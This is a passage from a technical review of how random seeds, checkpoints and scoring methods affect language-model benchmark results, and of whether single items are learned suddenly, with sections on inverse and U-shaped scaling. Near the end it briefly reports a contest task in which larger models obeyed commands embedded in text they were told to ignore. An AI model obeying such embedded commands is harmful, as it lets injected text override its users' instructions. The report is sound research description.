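These models are tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning caused most of their seed noise. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later studied pretraining alone, using 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Of these, 45 were new and five came from Pythia, an existing set of models. The seeds changed the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size that had sudden spikes in loss during training.

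The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option on about 62% of items. So models with nearly the same score may answer more than a third of the questions differently.

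Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, measured how much the probability of the correct answer to each item varied between eight seeds of the 410-million-parameter model at the same point in training. The standard deviation was 0.057 for an item at the 10th percentile of noisiness, 0.078 for the median item and 0.215 at the 90th percentile. If a median item has an average probability of 0.20, two runs could easily give it 0.12 and 0.28. These figures leave out 36% of the items, mainly those with probabilities below 0.10 or above 0.90, so we can infer little from them about items that a model almost never gets right.

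The table below gives whole-benchmark results for ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different random seeds, which changed only the initial weights. The binomial standard error in the last column comes from the confidence intervals published by Madaan and colleagues, who trained the models.

| Benchmark | Items | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
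| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MMLU, full texts | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, letters | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.14 |

If a change of seed affected each item independently, the true standard deviation across seeds could not exceed the binomial standard error. In the last three rows it is more than one and a half times that error, so a new seed there probably shifts many items together. With MMLU in letters, for example, models at chance level may favor different letters depending on the seed, though this is a guess.

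The initial weights and the data order, both set by the seed, each seem to affect a model's loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports loss for groups of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the last figure would be about 0.0105, but with only five models per group, the estimates are too rough to conclude much about how the effects combine.

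In measurements from 2026, averages over many tasks varied by a few tenths of a point between seeds. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The same runs differed by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP, a grammar test, and the measured effect of the training method under study ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed. *ReScraper* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.004 over five seeds for 400-million-parameter models, on a combined score of about 0.15. That was small enough to distinguish two training datasets whose mean scores differed by 0.012.

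### Checkpoints and the signal-to-noise ratio

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Scores move up and down between neighboring checkpoints, even late in training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge spanned a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints.

Measuring checkpoint noise takes only one training run. To test whether it can stand in for seed noise, researchers trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more seed noise. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation between benchmarks in noise from initial weights, and 86% in noise from data order. It is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but one run still doesn't show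 whether that run was lucky.

Their *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the spread of scores between models with the wobble within one run:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{s_n\,/\,\bar m_n}.$$

The numerator is the largest difference between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the mean score of all the models. In the denominator, *s*ₙ is the standard deviation of one model's last *n* checkpoints and *m̄*ₙ is their mean. At about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, the ratio was 40 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a text, but 0.9 on a 500-item subset of MATH. At 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, the ratio on the MATH subset was 4.5. A benchmark can thus be mostly noise when the available models are weak and become useful once they improve, which makes that improvement harder to forecast.

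Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which training datasets would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio gave more correct rankings (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. They also forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model with the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues. Across 30 tasks, the relative error of the forecast had a correlation of 0.65 with the noise in the large model's own checkpoints. Part of the reason is that if the target's score fluctuates by 2%, a forecast that lands within 1% of one checkpoint is partly lucky.

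They tried three remedies. One was to keep only the subtasks with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. Using 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised the share of correct rankings by 2.6 points. Another was to average each model's last few checkpoints, which raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average over all 30 tasks. Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced forecast errors on 20 of the 30 tasks.

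The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with *bits per byte*, the length-adjusted loss on the correct answer that Bhagia and colleagues used. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2 to 42 and the relative forecast error fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. The error fell on 73% of benchmarks, but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. These are forecasts of bits per byte, not accuracy, and the experiments did not test whether less noise helps locate an emergence threshold.

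### What averaging removes

Averaging over *n* items works well if the noise on different items is unrelated. If each item has noise of standard deviation *σ* and any two items have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

With *σ* = 0.2 and no correlation, the average over 1,000 items has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 2.1 points, and adding more items cannot bring it below 2.

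Noise is often nearly independent from item to item, so averaging over items reduces it. In the BERT experiments, runs with different pretraining seeds disagreed on about 10% of roughly 9,800 items. If those changes were independent, overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, and the measured values were 0.2 to 0.3. Haupt and colleagues found that HellaSwag's items were among the noisiest, yet its total score had the smallest standard deviation across seeds in the table above. Averaging over tasks can also reduce noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results from repeating the last 10% of a model's training on three different sets of data. The standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.9 points for single tasks and 0.1 points for the average of ten tasks.

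Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report a clear case of shared noise in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and always took the most probable token when testing. The scores on 1,000 items were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. Some items were logic questions with the answer True, False or Unknown. In one configuration, changing the seed cut accuracy on the "True" items from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had shifted toward answering "Unknown". Averaging this out would have required more seeds rather than more questions of the same type, and they calculated that detecting a 3.2-point difference between two recipes with 90% power would take about 40 seeds for each.

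Shared noise probably also explains why Heineman and colleagues gained little from using very large benchmarks. The score on one of them, which had about 33,000 questions written by a language model, varied more between checkpoints than the score on 300 questions from ARC Easy. If the changes on each item were independent, they would almost cancel out across 33,000 items.

Using fewer items also makes scores noisier, which matters for methods that pick out informative ones. Madaan and colleagues tested sets of 100 items that earlier researchers had chosen with item response models. The standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points on HellaSwag, from 0.41 to 1.16 on GSM8K and from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC Challenge. They concluded that such subsets can estimate a model's score fairly well but are risky for comparing models. However, if noise is independent between items, cutting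 HellaSwag from 10,042 items to 100 should by itself multiply the standard deviation by ten, to 2.1, which is close to the observed 2.06. The result is therefore strong evidence against small test sets but weak evidence against item response models fitted to full benchmarks.

They also measured how well success on each item tracked overall score, first among weaker models and then among the 14 strongest of their 70. The two measurements often disagreed, which is more troubling for forecasts. Items that every weaker model failed had shown no relation to overall score among those models, but some of them separated the strong models well. More seeds or answers from the weak models would improve the estimates of their pass rates, but might not show which hard items will matter later.

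Averaging over checkpoints removes short-term fluctuations but not the lasting effects of a run's seed, which all its checkpoints share. Averaging over seeds removes those effects, but the effects of the training data that all runs share remain. Using models from several developers helps only partly because, as Wang notes, similar models tend to do similarly on each question. That similarity is useful when comparing two models on the same items, since much of the shared error cancels in the difference. Neither this comparison nor more answers, seeds or checkpoints can correct for an item whose answer key is wrong.

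## Whether single items are learned suddenly or gradually

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of several sizes and tests them all on the same item. Every model trained with less than 10^23 FLOPs fails the item, and every larger model solves it. Researchers have proposed three explanations for this pattern.

One explanation for a jump on a single item is *sudden learning*. The item requires a skill that a model either has or lacks, and models acquire it at a particular scale. The benchmark's average can still rise smoothly because other items require other skills. Another explanation is a *threshold effect*. The probability of the correct answer grows steadily with scale, and the grade changes from 0 to 1 when the correct answer becomes more probable than every wrong answer. This is the 2023 metric argument applied to a single item. A third explanation is *random success*. At any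 given size, some training runs acquire the skill and others don't, and the share that do rises gradually with scale. The developer sees a jump because there was only one run per size.

These are compatible, since a model might learn a skill suddenly but at a random time. Whether learning looks sudden also depends on the axis. A skill may appear within a few hundred steps of one training run, yet appear at very different levels of compute across runs of different sizes.

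### Discrete skills and smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out how sudden learning could produce the smooth power laws that loss follows. They assume that what a model knows consists of discrete units, called *quanta*, each a fact or skill that the model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law. The share of tokens that depend on the *k*-th quantum is

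$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where *ζ*(*α*+1) is the constant that makes the shares sum to one. Suppose the loss on those tokens averages *b* before the model learns the quantum and *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has a mean loss of

$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

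Every step is abrupt, but there are so many small ones that the total falls smoothly.

To connect *n* with scale, they assume that each quantum uses the same number of parameters, so *n* is proportional to model size. They also assume that a model needs a fixed number *τ* of relevant examples to learn a quantum. A training set of *D* examples contains about *Dp*ₖ that require quantum *k*, so the model learns it once *D* reaches *τ*/*p*ₖ.

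This implies that a skill ten times rarer requires ten times as much data. It also requires a model 10^(1/(*α*+1)) times larger, because the skill lies that many times as far down the order. Michaud and colleagues measured *α* ≈ 0.083 on the Pythia models, which makes this factor 8.4. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the rarer skill's threshold is about 84 times higher. The hard part is measuring how often text requires a skill. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the model's weights in training. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

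They first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the mean loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the data had discrete skills built into them.

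For real text, they measured the loss of several Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss fell at one model size, but more often it fell at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token *monogenic* if predicting it depends on one quantum and *polygenic* if it depends on many.

The distinction lets the theory fit almost any curve, since many small drops in loss together look like a gradual decline. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. If a graded item requires five skills together, its loss may improve as the model learns each one, but its grade changes only when the model learns the rarest.

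A smooth loss curve for a single token can conceal sharper changes, at least in very small models. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups mostly matched digit positions. No group isolated the digits that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. They then split each change in loss into contributions from movement along different directions in the space of the model's weights, and grouped the digits again using these contributions. One of the new groups consisted of 97% carries, and 36% of the new groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the original groups. The 97% is probably somewhat inflated, because searching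 many directions gives more chances of finding a pure group.

### Loss curves of single tokens

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million parameters with different seeds and measured the loss on each of 1 million held-out tokens at 222 checkpoints. The loss on a single token often dropped suddenly, and sometimes rose suddenly, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

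Much of this was reproducible across runs. For the median token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The time when a token was learned, defined as the point where its loss had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum, correlated at 0.84 between runs. Models learned frequent tokens earlier, as one would expect from the theory of quanta.

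Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, went further and tried to rebuild the total loss curve from the single tokens. They fitted each token's loss with

$$\ell_i(x) \approx \ell_i^{\text{end}} + \Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(x-t_i))\big],$$

where *x* is the scale, *t*ᵢ the point at which the drop is half complete, *λ*ᵢ its steepness, Δᵢ its size and *ℓ*ᵢ^end the loss that remains afterwards. They then replaced all the individual drops with one average drop, shifted to each token's *t*ᵢ. The sum of these identical drops closely matched the slope of the real loss curve. This worked when *x* was the number of training steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, when it was the amount of data (50 runs with 1 to 35 billion tokens), and when it was model scale (60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters). The shape of the total thus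 depended mostly on when models learned each token.

That is good evidence that a token is learned mostly within part of the range, but weaker evidence that it is learned abruptly. As with the mixtures of item curves described earlier, the sum would look much the same if the drops were fairly wide, as long as they were narrow compared with the spread of the *t*ᵢ. The fitted formula also has only one drop per token, which may partly explain the disagreement with Michaud and colleagues, who saw most tokens improve at several sizes. These are also losses on ordinary text, whereas solving a benchmark item may take a long chain of correct tokens.

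### Smooth probabilities and sudden grades

The threshold effect depends on the probability curves of an item's individual options. In the per-item analysis described earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues found a correlation above 0.75 between log probability and compute for about 90% of ARC Challenge items, but the correlation weakened once the evaluator rescaled the probabilities of the listed options. Converting the log probability to a probability before this rescaling cannot change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. The ranking of the metrics by correlation with compute held in 82% to 90% of comparisons across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, depending on the type of correlation.

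Suppose that after rescaling, the correct option on a four-option item has a probability of 40%. The grade is 1 if the wrong options have 20% each, but 0 if one of them has 50%. The correct option's probability is enough to determine the grade only when it is above 50% or below 25%.

The point at which the grade flips can therefore be very uncertain even if every probability follows a smooth trend. Take the earlier example of an item with 2% on the correct option and 3% on the best wrong one before rescaling. Let the correct option's probability double with each tenfold increase in compute, while the wrong option's grows by a factor *g*. The correct option catches up after

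$$\frac{\log(3/2)}{\log(2/g)}$$

factors of ten. If the wrong option's probability doesn't grow at all, this takes about 4 times the compute. If it grows by a factor of 1.5 per tenfold increase, it takes 26 times, and if it grows by 1.8, about 7,000 times.

In the real data, the probabilities of the correct and wrong options tended to rise together. But among items with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel in a benchmark average, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the grade only if one of them is close in probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a trend to every wrong option of every item, but left open whether these trends could be extrapolated.

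These correlations don't show that learning is gradual, though. If an item's log probability rises slowly, jumps, and then rises slowly again, larger models still score higher, so the rank correlation is perfect. Even an ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.87 for a perfect step in the middle of an evenly spaced range, which is above the 0.75 cutoff. So the 90% figure shows that most items improve consistently with scale, but it doesn't measure how abruptly they improve.

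Information from other models may help predict which items will improve late. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models that shared one design but were trained on web pages collected in different years. For each of 16,239 benchmark items, they measured how much the loss on the question and its correct answer varied between the eight models, relative to its mean. They then tracked high-variation and low-variation items through the training of six other models. Among the models with very early checkpoints, the two groups started with nearly equal scores. By the end of training, the high-variation items scored higher in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 7.3 points on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and answering every item correctly scores 100.

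Most of that gap reflects difficulty, because it shrank to 1.4 points after adjustment for several measures of item difficulty. But on ARC and MMLU, variation specific to the correct answer predicted how fast that answer's lead over the best wrong option would grow late in training, even among items of similar difficulty. Su and colleagues found this in completed runs, with one run per model, so we don't yet know whether it would improve a real forecast.

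### Random success

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how chance affects success by training the same small models hundreds of times with different random seeds. For counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per model size, trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested on sequences of 60. For addition, they used 200 seeds per model size, trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores had two peaks, one for runs that generalized to the longer problems and one for runs that largely failed.

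On addition, the most common score (the mode) jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more gradually. The share of runs scoring above 20% also rose gradually, apart from a jump between two and three layers. Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0, and that the chance of success at six successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 90%. The mean climbs steadily from 9% to 81%, but the mode is 0 at the first three sizes and 90% at the last three. A developer who does one run per size has about a 40% chance of seeing a single clean jump. In most other cases, the scores go up and down.

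The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer, so thresholds in the metric can't fully explain them. There were also real thresholds in model capacity. On the counting task, no one-layer model generalized to the longer sequences, however wide it was. On addition, very successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, before the mode jumped. In the counting experiments, mean accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The dip came from a lower chance of success, while the mean among runs scoring at least 50% kept rising.

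Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0. At 10%, they split into one cluster near 0 and another at 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better with the same mixture. The distribution of MMLU loss across seeds also had more than one peak, whereas the distribution of loss on the training text had only one.

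A score near 0 is far below chance on a four-option test, so the failed runs must not have been giving valid answers. The experiment shows that luck affects whether a partly erased model relearns the answer format. It is weaker evidence about the knowledge that MMLU tests, or about large models trained from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions, again with 80 seeds. The test sentences distinguished the correct grammatical rule from a simpler one that also fit the training examples. Scores clustered around 70% for models with three layers, but with six layers most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. In this task, even the mean sometimes changed suddenly, jumping from near 0% to about 80% when 10% of the sentences that could hint at the correct rule actually did.

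*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to single benchmark items. It tests Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, on single prompts such as a sequence of numbers that the model had to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the sequence, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The training step at which models learned it varied by seed and was earlier, on average, in larger models.

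In the runs Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The rise coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the increase. So learning was sudden and random in these runs. The grading can't have produced the jump, because the jump was in a probability. However, they tested only a few elementary tasks, and all the models were small.

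This kind of randomness is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that a token's curves are similar across seeds. Those curves can resemble each other more than they resemble other tokens' curves and still differ enough that one run succeeds before training ends while another would need more training.

Haupt and colleagues' measurements across seeds suggest that all-or-nothing items are uncommon. If a fifth of runs always solved an item and the rest never did, the probability of a correct answer would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.40. That is about five times what they measured for the median item and nearly twice the 90th percentile. But their models were small and may have been far from learning most benchmark items, and their figures exclude many of the hardest ones.

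### Telling the explanations apart

To distinguish the explanations, researchers would need several model sizes, many seeds at each size, and a continuous measurement for every item, such as the log probability of each option or the pass rate over many answers.

| Explanation | Probability of a correct answer as scale grows | Different seeds at the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden learning | Jumps | Agree, except close to the jump |
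| Threshold effect | Changes gradually, though the grade flips | Scatter around one value |
| Random success | Jumps in single runs, rises gradually on average | Fall into two clusters |

The usual three seeds are too few to reveal two clusters. If 80% of runs succeed, three runs will all have the same outcome 52% of the time, and ten runs will do so 11% of the time. The Pythia runs include ten seeds per model size only for small models.

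A threshold effect is the best case for a forecaster, because the results of small models are useful even on items they fail. For multiple-choice items, the forecaster can measure the gap between the correct option and the strongest wrong option, and for written answers, a low but growing pass rate. The forecaster can then extrapolate that quantity for each item and add up the predicted grades, although the example with 2% and 3% shows how far off the predicted date for a single item can be.

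If models learn an item suddenly, their earlier results on it don't help forecast when they will learn it. A forecast would have to use other evidence, such as how often the skill appears in the training data or the order in which models usually acquire skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that this order is stable across model families and can be predicted from the models' internal representations.

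Sudden transitions can also have regular timing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The number of training updates before they form closely fits

$$U = e^{13.5}\,B^{-0.47}K^{-0.59},$$

where *B* is the batch size and *K* the length of text the model sees at once. In six settings with three seeds each, the average ranged from about 20,000 updates down to about 800. Doubling the batch size makes the transition come 28% earlier in updates. Each update then processes twice as much text, however, so the transition takes about 44% more compute. A threshold in FLOPs can thus move with a training setting that has nothing to do with model size.

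If success varies randomly between training runs, the forecast should be a probability. A developer who trains one large model sees only one outcome. If that model has a 50% chance of scoring 90% and a 50% chance of scoring 0, the mean is 45%, but no run will get that score. Repeated runs of small models can show how the chance of success grows with scale, which one run at each size cannot. Checking the forecast is harder, because one failed large run is compatible with a predicted success rate of 70%.

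## Opposite trends on easy and hard items behind a flat score

Wu and Lo (ICLR 2025) gave evidence that a benchmark score can stay flat because gains on some items cancel losses on others. On benchmarks with an emergence threshold, they found that models below the threshold at first get better at the easy items and worse at the hard ones as they grow, and that both trends later reverse. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents their result as a counterpoint to the view that scale is the main driver of emergence. If they are right, scores on groups of items could signal a coming jump while the average is still flat. But some of the pattern may come from how they sorted the items.

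### How Wu and Lo scored and sorted items

They tested 56 models from 19 families, including Pythia, Llama and Qwen, and took each model's training compute from Ruan and colleagues' data. Their three main benchmarks, all multiple choice, were MMLU, Persian-QA and a set of arithmetic questions.

Accuracy says little about models near chance, so they scored each item with a *target-conditioned Brier score*. If *P*ᵢ(*j*) is the probability a model gives to option *j* of item *i*, and *y* is the correct option, the score is

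$$s_i = -(1-p_i)^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{P_i(y)}{\sum_j P_i(j)}.$$

The score depends only on the correct option's share of the probability a model assigns to the listed options. It ranges from −1, when that share is 0%, to 0, when it is 100%. The ordinary Brier score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

With four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly gives the correct one 25% and scores −(0.75)² = −0.5625. Suppose a larger model gives the correct option 45% on one item and 5% on another. The scores are now −0.3025 and −0.9025, and their average is −0.6025. Both items have changed a lot, but the average has moved by only 0.04. (It moves down because the square punishes the loss a little more than it rewards the gain. For the average to stay exactly flat, the gains have to be slightly larger than the losses.)

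To sort the items by difficulty, Wu and Lo first set an emergence threshold for each benchmark, at about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs for MMLU, 6 × 10^22 for arithmetic and 2 × 10^23 for Persian-QA. They then averaged each item's score over all the models below the threshold as a measure of its difficulty. Finally, they ranked the items and divided them into groups, ten for most of their plots and three for the forecasting procedure they built on the result. They plotted each group's mean score against compute for all the models, including those used to rank the items.

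The method needs a list of answer options, which tasks where a model writes out its answer don't provide. On one such task, unscrambling words, the number of wrong tokens barely separated easy items from hard ones and was only loosely related to exact-match accuracy.

### The pattern on six benchmarks

On all three main benchmarks, scores on the hard groups fell and then rose in a U shape. Scores on the easy groups followed an inverted U and then rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out. Above it, both rose, so the average climbed quickly.

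Three more BIG-Bench tasks fit the pattern less neatly. On analogical similarity, the hard groups showed only a very mild U. The easiest group had not turned upward by the threshold, while the next two had turned upward long before it. Wu and Lo describe Hindu knowledge and conceptual combinations as having the U in the easy groups and the inverted U in the hard ones. This is probably a mistake, since they then say that analogical similarity "also" has the U in its hard groups.

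Six items from the easiest MMLU group and six from the hardest illustrate the pattern in three Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. One easy item asks what people make from cacao seeds. The share of probability on "chocolate" rose from 37% in the smallest model to 71% in the next, then fell to 32% in the largest. A hard item asks which features all fresh impact craters have in common. The share on the correct answer, "A and B only", fell from 17% to 2%, then rose to 14%. One of the twelve items, which asks how many units a company should produce in a quarter, doesn't follow the pattern. The share on the correct answer, 33,000, fell from 44% to 28% to 25%.

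### Inverse scaling and its reversal

Researchers already knew that larger models can do worse on a task than smaller ones, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a contest to find examples (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). They received 99 submissions, tested them on models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, and gave prizes to 11 tasks. Contestants could check their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, so the organizers also used private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case someone had picked examples that showed inverse scaling only on GPT-3.

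They proposed four causes. A model may repeat a memorized phrase instead of following its instructions, imitate common mistakes in its training text, or follow a misleading pattern in the worked examples it receives. The fourth cause, the relevant one here, is a *distractor task*, an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to a different answer. For instance, one prize-winning dataset contains negated versions of ordinary questions, such as what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models can't handle the format, so they guess. Larger ones can identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they choose "dog". On this dataset, many model families fell below chance beyond roughly 10^22 FLOPs.

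McKenzie and colleagues noted that scores might recover if a still larger model could also do the real task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found such recoveries with PaLM models. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Scores became U-shaped on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling with scale on four, and rose throughout on one. With a single worked example in the prompt, the four falling curves became U-shaped or flat.

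These recoveries were often partial. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. There were only four PaLM sizes, so some of the upturns are based on one model. Wei and colleagues suggested that distractor tasks cause the U shape, but they called this speculative and did not test it.

One task in the contest also produced an inverted U. The model is told to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOPs and then got worse, as models became good enough at following instructions to obey the commands they should have ignored. Unlike in Wu and Lo's easy groups, performance did not rise again.

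### Testing the distractor explanation

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested the explanation on negated questions by measuring its two parts separately in GPT-3 models. Accuracy on the original questions rose roughly in a straight line with model size. The ability to tell an original question from its negated version stayed low and then rose in an S-curve.

A simple formula shows how these combine. Let *q* be the accuracy on the original two-option questions and *u* the chance that the model takes the negation into account and flips its answer. If the two are independent, accuracy on the negated questions is

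$$A_{\text{neg}} = uq + (1-u)(1-q).$$

While *u* is zero, this equals 1 − *q*, so accuracy on the negated questions falls by as much as accuracy on the originals rises. A benchmark split evenly between original and negated questions would then score exactly 50%, however much the models improved on the originals. The table uses invented values of *q* and *u*.

| Original questions correct (*q*) | Negation taken into account (*u*) | Negated questions correct | Average of both halves |
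|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 88% |

Opposite trends can therefore cancel exactly and leave the average flat. In that case, the emergence threshold is the point at which models start to take the "not" into account. Scoring the halves separately would show that the models' knowledge is growing, but not when *u* will rise.

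Prompts and training changed the shape of the curve. As GPT-3 grew, its accuracy fell under a plain prompt, fell and then rose when the prompt included a hint, and rose throughout when the prompt contained examples with written-out reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that all three curves are parts of one U, and that a stronger prompt moves the turning point to smaller models. They drew their 100 test questions from those whose original versions larger models clearly answered better, so the selection partly accounts for the downward stretch. The measurements of *u* are more informative because the choice of questions did not force them to follow an S-curve.

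Wu and Lo use distractors and negation to explain their hard groups, and some of their examples fit. On the crater item, the middle Pythia model put 82% of its probability on "ejecta", which is true of fresh craters but incomplete. On an item about which trait natural enemies have *not* selected for, the same model put 49% on "chemical defenses", a natural choice if it missed the "EXCEPT" in the question. But the smallest model had already put 48% on that answer, so the distractor can't explain why the larger model did worse.

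A few examples can't settle this, since almost any wrong option on a well-written test is meant to be tempting. A more systematic check is to compare wrong answers across model families. As models approach the bottom of the U, they should converge on the *same* wrong option if a distractor is misleading them, whereas their wrong answers should scatter if the hard items are mostly unlucky ones. Wu and Lo's data include a probability for every option, so this check would need no new training.

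Zhao and colleagues explain the U differently, based on the counting experiments described earlier. The mean dipped in those experiments because fewer training runs succeeded. Wu and Lo have only one run for most of their models, so their curves can't show whether the dip has this cause or comes from a distractor that affects every run.

### Double descent on easy items

For the easy groups, Wu and Lo point to *deep double descent*, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. In the standard account, the rise peaks near the size at which the network can only just fit all of its training data exactly.

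Double descent matches the shape of the curve, but its mechanism is a poor fit. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters trains on about 300 billion tokens and can't come close to memorizing them. Double descent also doesn't explain why the bump should appear on easy items while scores on hard items move in the opposite direction, or why it should be absent from other benchmarks used to test the same models. It seems more plausible that, much as in Kaplun and colleagues' example of corn cobs and honeycombs, a weak model gets some items right from a crude association, and a somewhat better one drops that association before learning anything to replace it.

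### What happens with other scores and other tasks

Wu and Lo repeated the analysis on three benchmarks without an emergence threshold: ARC, HellaSwag and a BIG-Bench task on understanding stories. Neither the U nor the inverted U appeared. Most groups improved steadily, and the easiest and hardest groups on ARC and HellaSwag stayed flat.

They also computed the score without rescaling the probabilities among the listed options. On arithmetic and Persian-QA, no group got worse with scale, and the average no longer rose sharply. On MMLU, the average still stayed flat and then jumped. The hardest arithmetic and Persian-QA groups scored about −1 throughout, because the models gave almost no probability to any listed option.

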